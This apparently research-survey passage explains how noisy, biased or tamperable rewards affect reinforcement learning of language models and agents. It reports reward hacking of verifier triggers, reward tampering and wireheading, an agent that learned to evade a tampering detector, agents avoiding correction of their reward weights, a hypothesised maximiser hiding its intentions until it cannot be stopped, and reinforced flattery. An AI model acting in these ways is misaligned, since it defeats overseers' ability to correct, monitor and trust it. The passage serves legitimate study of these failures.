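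A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division. There the correction multiplies every reward update by 1/(1 − a − b), which is close to changing the learning rate. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a similar method in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The correction also gives the reward more weight against any penalty for leaving the reference policy. El Mansouri and colleagues tried the correction on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model reached 74.3 percent with clean rewards. At a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, it reached 69.4 percent without the correction and 71.2 percent with it. At a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, it reached 48.4 percent without the correction and 56.3 percent with it.

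A small Llama model did better with corrected noisy rewards (71.0 percent) than with clean ones (65.7 percent). El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regularizer.

### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether random errors only slow a model down or also change where it ends up. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. In their simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, GRPO changes p at the rate

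dp/dt = −η × (1 − a − b)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the observed reward. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of 1 − a − b decides the direction. If it is positive, p falls towards zero however noisy the verifier is, and more noise only makes the fall slower. If it is negative, p rises towards one.

They tested this on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems before training. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps.

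| Wrong answers passed (a) | Right answers failed (b) | 1 − a − b | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changes at the point the formula predicts. Passing wrong answers also did more damage than failing right ones at the same index, probably because GRPO divides by σ. When the model is right 13 percent of the time, a verifier that fails 70 percent of right answers and all wrong ones (b = 0.7, a = 0) passes only 4 percent of answers, so σ is about 0.19. With the rates swapped, it passes 74 percent and σ is about 0.44. The initial push towards right answers is therefore more than twice as strong in the first case.

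The runs ended too early to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. There is also a theoretical reason to expect that they often won't. Rad and colleagues switched off the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With the penalty on, training settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. Random errors weaken only the reward's effect, so training settles closer to the reference policy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that final accuracy is then strictly lower, and the equilibrium in Rad and colleagues' own equation with a penalty also depends on the index.

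*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests the optimistic prediction that random errors only delay learning. It trains two small Qwen models on GSM8K with errors injected into the rewards and increases the number of answers sampled per problem. The accuracy gap between noisy and clean rewards persisted despite substantially more computation. In practice, random errors can lower final accuracy as well as delay learning, even when they don't change the direction of learning.

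Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests passed. In their main experiment, they flipped all the test results for a whole group of answers at once. With up to 20 percent of groups flipped, the validation reward stayed within 1 point of the 89 out of 100 it reached without flips. It was 2 points lower at 30 percent and substantially lower at 40 percent. These figures don't establish a safe threshold, because the 95 percent interval at a flip rate of 20 percent runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

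Whole-group flips are also a mild error. They reverse the sign of each answer's weight, so with flip probability p the expected weight is 1 − 2p times the clean one. Flipping single answers can make a group affect training when it shouldn't. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong. The clean rewards are equal, so the group has no effect on training, and the same is true if all eight flip. If only one flips, GRPO gives that answer a weight of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, and the model learns to prefer one wrong answer over the other seven. At a flip rate of 10 percent, Plesner and colleagues measured final scores of 88.3 for whole-group flips and 86.3 for single-answer flips, against 88.4 with clean rewards, though the single-answer figure comes from only two runs.

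The effect of flipped rewards also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Lv and colleagues, a Qwen model improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500 even with the rewards for 40 percent of questions flipped. Without noise, it reached 75.9 percent. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30 percent flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

### When error rates depend on the answer

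All of this assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. If a wrong answer y passes with probability a(y) and a right answer x fails with probability b(x), then x scores higher on average only when a(y) + b(x) is below 1. Low average error rates don't guarantee this for every pair. Suppose a verifier passes every answer that contains a certain phrase and rejects all other wrong answers. If one wrong answer in a hundred contains the phrase, the average a is 0.01. But if a model learns to use the phrase every time, all its wrong answers pass and the average rises to 1. Subtracting the original average from the scores would not correct this.

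Egashira and colleagues built such verifiers for sums of long decimals, a task on which their two models improved from about 20 percent to about 90 percent with clean rewards. Random errors at rates of 20 and 50 percent mostly delayed learning. A verifier that rejected correct answers written in a particular format also mostly delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English caused only a longer delay. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while the other model evaded the language detector by repeating English words.

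Verifiers that passed wrong answers had worse effects. When the verifier passed any answer within a set distance of the right one, nearly every answer was passing by about step 50, and accuracy levelled off. When it passed any answer containing "Certainly", the model mostly added the word before valid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy then stalled at 64.3 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with clean rewards. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. The model had learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output instead of doing the arithmetic.

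To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is how far the true reward of answers containing it is above or below average. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, and those with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to die out. The overall error rate did not predict the damage well. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produces strictly fewer errors than accepting them on both sides, but it did more damage, perhaps because it taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

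These errors were deliberately simple and limited to one task. Real verifiers also make errors that depend on the question and that a model can't easily exploit. Zhu and Kang, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, replaced reference solutions with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the solutions were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. One method of correcting for noise failed here even when it had the true error rates.

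### Spurious rewards

A loss of only 9.8 points with every solution wrong is hard to explain if the model gets its information from the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A random reward has a + b = 1, so by the derivation above it should have taught the model nothing. Plesner and colleagues say the same work found that Qwen models can also learn from incorrect rewards.

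Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of a piece of text. If the limit is 20 percent, a word with a probability of 1 percent can rise to 1.2 percent, and clipping cancels any further upward push. For a word at 90 percent, the cap would be 108 percent, which it can never reach. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping cancels more of the upward pushes on rare words, so the net effect favours what the model already tends to write. This Qwen model already tended to reason in a code-like style that suits maths problems, so strengthening that habit raised its score.

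Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. This fits an explanation based on what the model already knew, but it also fits contamination of the training data with test problems. When Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, against 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Qwen had probably seen the test in its training data, and random rewards may have helped it recall the answers. Wu and colleagues also report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark free of such contamination. The gains in the original work also largely disappeared on the AIME 2025 competition.

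A third group, Chen and colleagues, argues that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal, and reports gains in some models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unsettled because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. I put more weight on contamination as an explanation for the size of the MATH-500 gain, but it doesn't explain gains in uncontaminated models.

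In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use a Qwen model, so the dispute is also relevant to much of the evidence about noisy verifiers.

### Rewards a model makes for itself

Some methods don't use a verifier. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers a question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it score 1 and the rest score 0. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.9 to 40.2 percent.

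At the start of training, the model's most common answer was correct for only 37 percent of questions, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were right. Suppose the correct answer is 40 and the model gives ten wrong answers, two of them 12 and the other eight all different. The vote picks 12 and wrongly rewards the two answers that match it, but the other eight correctly score 0.

Despite the high average, training pushes the model toward wrong answers on any question where the correct answer loses the vote. Every correct answer to that question then fails (b = 1) and some wrong ones pass (a > 0), so the index 1 − a − b equals −a, which is negative. The model also becomes more consistent during training, so more of its wrong answers match the wrong majority. In one majority-vote run by He and colleagues, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps,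 while the observed reward kept rising. In another group's run, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent as its reward rose.

Other methods reward confidence, for instance by scoring how strongly the model's probabilities favour the words it chose. These rewards can also favour a confident mistake. One group found that a model exploited a frozen copy of its own confidence scorer near step 100, while a scorer that changed along with the model kept working for 150 steps. In other work, longer runs collapsed even with a changing scorer. He and colleagues found that with every self-generated reward they studied, training first sharpened the model's existing preferences and eventually collapsed. This happened by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings, although small training sets were safer.

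A little outside evidence helps considerably. In one experiment, correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Another method checks the majority answer with a formal proof in the language Lean before rewarding it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers.

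### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The experiments so far suggest that the damage from an error depends on what the model is already likely to write. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out why, for a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs to a single prompt. Each output y has a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest version, where learning about one output doesn't affect the logits of the others, policy gradient changes the logit of y at the rate

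π(y) × (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its proxy reward, and V is the average proxy reward under the current policy.

According to this expression, two kinds of error do little harm. The first is an error in how far an output's proxy reward lies below V. The output's logit falls whether the reward is slightly too low or far too low, and the difference matters little. The exception is the best output, whose proxy reward must not fall below V. The second is an error in the reward of an improbable output, because the factor π(y) makes that output's contribution tiny. Shang and colleagues prove that errors confined to sufficiently improbable outputs barely change the trained policy over a fixed period.

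"Sufficiently" is a strong condition here, because the permitted probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The result is therefore consistent with the trigger experiments, in which a verifier with a very low initial error rate could still ruin a model. An output that is rare at first can become common if its reward is high and training lasts long enough.

The more surprising claim is that an error can help. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and many bad ones with a reward of −1 share the remaining probability. The average reward V is −0.62. The logit of the best output grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and that of the mediocre one at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, over 17 times as fast. The policy therefore moves to the mediocre output first. Once it produces that output almost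 every time, V is close to 0.8. The best output then has an advantage of only 0.2 and very little probability, so learning almost stops.

Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well. V drops to −0.98, only the best output is above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. However, if the best output starts with probability p, the guaranteed ratio between the two training times grows slowly as p shrinks. Training time is at least about p^(−14/13) with the accurate reward and at most about p^(−1) with the wrong one. When p is one in a million, the guaranteed ratio is about three, ignoring constants, though the real delay may be longer. The same mechanism makes it harmful to give a bad but likely output a middling score, even if the score is too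 low to make that output the policy's final choice.

The proofs assume exact gradients, very small steps and a simple policy with fixed features, none of which holds for a large language model. The benefit of underrating a mediocre output may also vanish if that output resembles the best one, because learning to produce the mediocre output can then help the policy learn the best one.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a Qwen model that had to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, training with half points could leave it satisfying only that one, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the model was about equally likely to satisfy each constraint, both rewards tended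 to work. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both constraints with partial credit but not with the all-or-nothing reward. If the model almost never satisfies both at the start, an all-or-nothing reward gives it very little to learn from.

They also used the theory to evaluate reward models. The standard test is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer highest. Their harm-aware version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected answers score below the language model's current average, since training would not favour those answers. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. The harm-aware version was usually better than ranking accuracy at predicting which reward models would produce the largest improvement,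 but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers, another change based on the theory, did not consistently help.

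## Rewards that are wrong in particular situations

A verifier that passes every answer containing the word "python" makes the same mistake each time, and so does a moisture probe that always reads dry. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, introduced a model of such errors, the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. It keeps the states, actions and transitions of an ordinary decision process but separates the true reward from the observed one. The true reward function Ṙ gives each state s a reward between 0 and 1. The corruption function C takes the state and its true reward, and returns the number the agent sees:

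R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

Wherever the signal works, C returns the true reward Ṙ unchanged. In the running example from Everitt and colleagues, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The agent always knows which state it is in but knows neither Ṙ nor C, so Everitt and colleagues measure its *worst-case regret*, its regret in the least favourable of all the environments it might be facing.

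Random errors in the reward push an agent in no particular direction, but an agent that maximises observed reward will end up in a state where the error is large and favourable. Suppose one state in a thousand shows a reward of 1 but is really worth 0. A robot that wanders at random gets a false reading on about one step in a thousand, while one that maximises observed reward gets a false reading on nearly every step, because it finds that state and stays there. An error in the other direction does less harm, because a robot that avoids a good state showing 0 loses little if other states are nearly as good.

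Maximising observed reward loses at most 2ε of true reward per step if every observed reward is within ε of the true one. This bound is too loose to help in the shower or the CoastRunners lagoon, where the observed reward is very high and the true reward is close to zero, so ε must be large.

### The shower and the cake

Without some assumption about the errors, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. Everitt and colleagues prove this in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If the agent might face any true reward function combined with any corruption function, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst possible policy.

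The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a state worth Ṙ(s) is worth 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function compensates so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. If it earns x over t steps in one, it earns t − x in the other. For example, over 100 steps in an environment where the best policy earns 100 and the worst earns 0, a policy that earns 70 has a regret of 30. In the mirror image, it earns 30 and has a regret of 70. No policy can get both regrets below 50, and the worst policy has a regret of 100.

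Suppose the house robot can either stand in the shower or, say, bake cakes. Standing in the shower turns out terribly in the environment where the shower's reward is false, and baking cakes turns out terribly in the environment where the cakes' reward is false and the shower's is genuine. Most people would choose the cakes because they assume the shower's reward is more likely to be false, but this robot makes no such assumption.

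Everitt and colleagues don't consider the theorem surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. It is useful for testing proposed remedies, because any method meant to overcome corrupt rewards must rely on some assumption.

### Treating the reward as evidence

One reasonable assumption is that errors are rare. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers can guarantee that some states are *safe*, such as the laboratory where they built the agent, and that at most q of the remaining *risky* states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and at least half the risky states are worth at least one half.

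An agent that maximises observed reward still fails, because it moves into the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence of the true reward can do just as badly. This second agent starts with a probability for each combination of true reward and corruption function, updates those probabilities as it observes rewards, and maximises the expected *true* reward, so it doesn't pursue a high reading in the shower for its own sake. In some classes of environment with at most two corrupt states, both agents have a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states.

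Suppose ten risky rooms have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the Bayesian agent settles in the room with the highest expected true reward, which might be the one with an observed reward of 1. But the agent would observe the same ten rewards if that room were really worth 0.1 and the room with an observed reward of 0.1 were really worth 1. In that case, only two rooms are corrupt, but the agent loses 0.9 per step forever.

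An agent that distrusts perfect scores is no safer. If it settles in the room that reads 0.8, the worst case is an environment where that room and the room that reads 0.1 are the two with wrong readings. The agent can't discover its mistake by waiting, because each room gives the same reading on every visit.

The theorem describes the worst case, whereas a Bayesian agent is designed to do well on average. If its initial probabilities match how errors occur, no agent with the same readings can do better on average. But if those probabilities are wrong, experience never corrects them. Choosing at random among many high-scoring rooms limits the worst-case loss, which is the idea behind quantilisation, one of the robust objectives.

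### Checking a reward from somewhere else

The agent in the ten rooms can observe a room's reward only while standing in it, so it has no other reading to check that reward against. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone how much reward it should get for standing in the shower. They assume that corruption depends on the state the agent is in, not the state it asks about. The short circuit would therefore corrupt every reading the robot takes in the shower, including readings about the kitchen, but none that it takes in the kitchen.

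The paper's smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the reward of state 1, then of state 2, with a question mark for a reward the agent can't observe from its current state.

| Feedback | Observed from state 1 | Observed from state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
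| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent can rule out every answer except (0, 1), because any other answer would mean that both states were corrupt, which it knows is false. With ordinary feedback, it can rule out only (1, 0), for the same reason.

The decoupled agent's readings happened to agree. If it had observed (0, 1) from state 1 and (1, 1) from state 2, it couldn't have known which to believe. The general theorem therefore has a stronger condition, that the agent must be able to observe every state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states (at least three when q = 1). In the second case, at most q of those states give a wrong reading, so more than q give the right one and a majority vote identifies the true reward.

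Under this condition, the agent can learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time, and the Bayesian agent's regret per step falls to zero. However, the guarantee is impractical. The proof relies on a random walk, and its bound is about 21 billion steps for an environment with ten states, four actions and a travel time of at most five steps between any two states.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if nothing is corrupt, because the agent observes each state's reward only from that state. Learning from demonstrations does somewhat better, because a person's choice between two actions carries information about the states those actions lead to. But that information is usually only about nearby states, so the agent may still learn about a given state from too few others.

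Everitt and colleagues construct a case where demonstrations mislead the agent. To illustrate, suppose a robot in a study always sees its owner pull the door shut, yet half the time they both end up in the hall. The owner may want to stay, with a latch that fails half the time. Or the owner may want to leave, with a door that sticks half the time, and something in the study makes the robot mistake a push for a pull. The robot sees the same thing in both cases. If it considers a misreading less likely than a bad latch, it stays in the study for good, with maximal regret if the owner wanted the hall. Watching from the hall would not help, because the owner's actions there have no effect. This case is much more contrived than the shower example, so learners of this kind may be less vulnerable than ordinary agents.

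Stories are a more promising source because a robot could hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Occasional careful evaluation by a person can also meet the condition, if the robot receives the evaluations in a safe place such as the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues conclude that both methods could overcome sensory errors under fairly realistic assumptions, and that an agent with several sources of evidence is probably safest.

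That conclusion covers only errors in how the agent receives the feedback. Someone who misjudges the value of a shower will misjudge it no matter which room the robot asks from, and a majority vote would confirm the mistake. The stories in a collection can also share a bias. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that errors like these call for different assumptions.

The theorem also assumes that the agent draws the right conclusion from a cross-check. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this on language models with a game of two buttons, one of which pays a point. A scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After round 4, the payouts may swap, the scorekeeper may start to report the opposite of every result, or both. A swap with an honest scorekeeper and a lie without a swap produce identical reports, so more reports can't help the model tell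 them apart. Nik Khah then added a verified record of the real result of one round. Because a scorekeeper who starts lying in this game never stops, that record is enough to tell the two cases apart.

The larger models almost always recognised a liar. But when nothing had changed and the record confirmed the report, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model still called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38 percent of the time. It could read the prompts well enough, since it answered perfectly when the prompt stated the answer. Its accuracy on honest scorekeepers was also about 34 percentage points lower when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5, which had no bearing on the answer. The models dated from 2024 and had to reply with a single letter, without written reasoning, so current models that reason first may well do better. Still, an agent with this bias would discard a lot of accurate reward.

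### Corruption that stands out from its surroundings

An agent can sometimes find false rewards without a second vantage point. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that similar states have similar true rewards and that corrupt rewards differ sharply from those of similar states. The designers supply a distance d(x, y) between any two states, and the true rewards of x and y may differ by at most that distance. If the observed rewards differ by more, the two states conflict. The main assumption is that every corrupt state conflicts more with the honest states than any honest state does with all other states.

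The algorithm ranks states by how badly they conflict with the rest. It marks states as corrupt in that order, starting with the worst, until it reaches one that conflicts with no unmarked state. It then replaces the observed reward of each corrupt state x with the lowest value that the unmarked states allow, which is the maximum of R(y) − d(x, y) over all unmarked states y.

One of the test environments is a five-by-five grid with a goal in the top left corner and rewards that rise towards it. The top right corner shows a reward of 11, while the cells next to it show 7 and 6. Adjacent cells are 1 apart, so their true rewards can differ by at most 1, and the corner's 11 conflicts with both neighbours. Since one neighbour has a reward of 7, the corner must be worth at least 6, which is its true reward.

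An ordinary agent trained on the corrupt rewards in this grid went straight to a false corner and earned an average true reward of 48 per episode. An agent using the detection algorithm learned the optimal policy and earned 64, though it needed 1.8 times as many episodes as an agent that saw the true rewards. Mancuso and colleagues prove that their method finds an optimal policy if at least one such policy avoids every corrupt state. The method still worked in a second grid, where the best route had to cross corrupt cells.

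Both grids were built to satisfy the main assumption, but real rewards often violate it. For the watering robot, one watering too many changes the reward from +1 to −1, so an algorithm that treated dry and wet soil as neighbouring states would find conflicts between accurate readings. It would miss a false reward that rises gradually over a wide region. The method also depends on how the designers set the distances, because nothing conflicts if they are too large, and states with accurate rewards conflict with one another if they are too small.

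### Agents that can alter the signal

The reward errors described so far were part of the environment, but a more capable agent might create them itself. Researchers often call this *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a bar that sent current to the reward centre of their own brains. The broader term *reward tampering* also covers interference with the people or data that shape the reward.

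*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking that needs a different remedy. Better scoring rules might have kept the boat in CoastRunners on course, but they wouldn't stop an agent that can overwrite its score.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this possibility with an imaginary device they call the *delusion box*. All the agent's observations pass through the box, and the agent can program the box to change them. At the start, the box changes nothing. Their idealised agents have unlimited computing power and have already explored their surroundings.

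A reward maximiser programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, and would earn an average reward of r if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds when r = 0.5.

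Other aims don't necessarily keep an agent from using the box. An agent that wants to make certain observations programs the box to display them, and one that wants to predict its observations correctly uses the box to make them trivially predictable. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau consider, only the one that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone in the long run, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. This is of limited help to a designer who wants an agent to do a specific task, such as watering plants.

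In an extension, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. Once the box supplies perfect reward, the reward maximiser can lose reward only by losing its code, so it behaves like an agent that aims only to survive. Ring and Orseau show this only for a special case, and present their results as arguments, not theorems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) further argues that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser would expect people to shut it down if they discovered the tampering, so it would hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

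These arguments describe what is optimal for an agent that maximises observed reward. They don't establish that training produces such an agent, which would first have to discover tampering and then learn that it increases its reward. In a small-scale experiment in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents in a grid game did learn worse behaviour when they could interfere with their own reward. All 20 training runs solved the game normally, but only 4 of 20 did when the agent had an extra action that reset its reward signal. The mean score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of a comparable agent trained on the task reward alone. Late in training, though, the agents were not resetting constantly. They used the reset on only 7.9 percent of steps, about half as often as if they had chosen actions at random.

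### Judging plans by the current reward function

One response is to keep the agent away from its reward signal with locks or encryption. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences, so they look for designs in which tampering brings no benefit. They use *causal influence diagrams*, which show the agent's actions, the state of the world and the rewards as nodes, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain from influencing something only if a path of arrows leads from an action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

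Their example is a grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward is

w_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + w_r × (rocks in the goal area)

where each weight is +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the weights start out the wrong way round. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them. The agent can also flip either weight itself by stepping on a particular tile. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both weights to +1 and collects everything.

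As a remedy, Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. If θₜ is the reward function's weights at time t, an agent planning at time k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₖ) over future steps, whereas an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₜ). Changing the weights no longer directly raises a plan's value, because the agent evaluates the plan with the old weights.

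The agent may still care about the weights if they affect what it does later. If it takes into account that a corrected version of itself would collect diamonds, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because collecting diamonds scores very badly under its current weights. If it instead plans as though its current weights would govern all its future actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles. The user corrects it in passing, and it then collects diamonds. However, such an agent also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce this indifference, while some variants of a related algorithm, SARSA, may produce the agent that resists correction.

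Even the indifferent agent has a motive to tamper unless its reward depends only on the state of the world and its reward function has no direct effect on the world. The second condition can fail when others can inspect the reward function. For example, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince a trading partner that it will cooperate.

Other designs let the agent plan for corrections without being able to steer them. The agent can treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward, as in assistance games, or it can use the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some harmless default policy. In the grid, the default could be to walk to the user and stay there. Such an agent has an incentive to learn about the intended reward, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that it might do so by unacceptable means, such as forcibly interrogating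 the user.

An agent can also give its reward function false information without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's field of view, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world, not on its raw observations. An agent that taped up the pictures knows they are not diamonds. For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and those beliefs must track progress on the task. Further training can also change a network's internal representation, so the same numbers may come to stand for a different belief.

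The analysis identifies motives but does not test algorithms. None of these designs makes the reward function correct. In the grid, even the indifferent agent would keep collecting rocks if the user never corrected the weights.

### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea of decoupled feedback into algorithms that can train neural networks. Their agent learns from *approval*, a supervisor's score for how good an action is, including all its consequences. Because the score already accounts for the future, the agent maximises only the approval for its current action and does not plan ahead.

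At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor about the other, then learns only from the answer. Suppose pressing a certain button adds 100 to whatever score comes back. An ordinary agent that presses it receives 100 extra points for pressing, so it learns to press again. In the decoupled version, the extra points go to the action the agent asked about, which may have been "water the fern". Written out, the average policy-gradient update is

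E[(δ(s,k) + c)∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ(s,k)∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k|s)]

where k is the action the agent asks about, δ is the honest approval and c is the amount added by tampering. The last factor is always zero, for the same reason that subtracting an average score leaves the expected update unchanged. The tampering therefore makes learning noisier but doesn't push it in any direction. Splitting the expectation in this way requires c to be independent of k, which is why the agent must draw its two actions separately.

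The experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks. The agent's task was to collect apples, but it could also change its feedback by pushing the blocks.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
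| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True reward, stored out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is roughly the rate of accidental tampering, and decoupled policy gradient matched it. But most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came with the switch to approval, before any decoupling. Approval agents don't plan ahead, so they tamper when they happen to pass a block but won't make a detour to reach one. They also had better information, because Uesato and colleagues computed the approval scores with a network trained on the true rewards, which would not be available in a real application.

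Penalizing an agent whenever a detector flags tampering can teach it to evade the detector. When Uesato and colleagues tested the tampering detector on an ordinary agent that had not trained against it, it caught every episode with tampering. An agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46 percent of episodes.

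REALab is also an easier test than many real settings. *REALab* (2020) notes that the platform allows a small range of tampering compared with the real world, and that tampering is less likely because the blocks are less closely connected to the task than human feedback usually is.

The assumption most likely to fail outside the simulation is that tampering raises the score for every question equally. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandising* if it specifically raises its own score, and their guarantee does not cover such actions. Take a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If it makes the user rate everything more generously, decoupling removes the benefit. If it gradually persuades the user that a good assistant flatters constantly, flattery scores higher whenever the assistant asks about it, and decoupled training will reinforce it.

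## Rewards from judges who see only part of what happened

A judge can score only what they believe happened. An owner who rates her plants from the doorway, for example, has to guess at the back of each one. Training therefore raises the judge's opinion of the outcome, and it improves the outcome itself only to the extent that the judge's opinion tracks it.

The problem grows as agents do more work that their judges don't see. A coding assistant may run dozens of commands and read web pages its user never opens, then receive one thumbs-up or thumbs-down for the result.

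### Training on a judge's beliefs

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this fault in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of attempts, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores.

An attempt is a full sequence of states s, with a true return G(s). The judge sees only a sequence of observations o, such as a log file. From o the judge forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of states that might have occurred. The judge's estimate of the attempt's value is

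Ĝ(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

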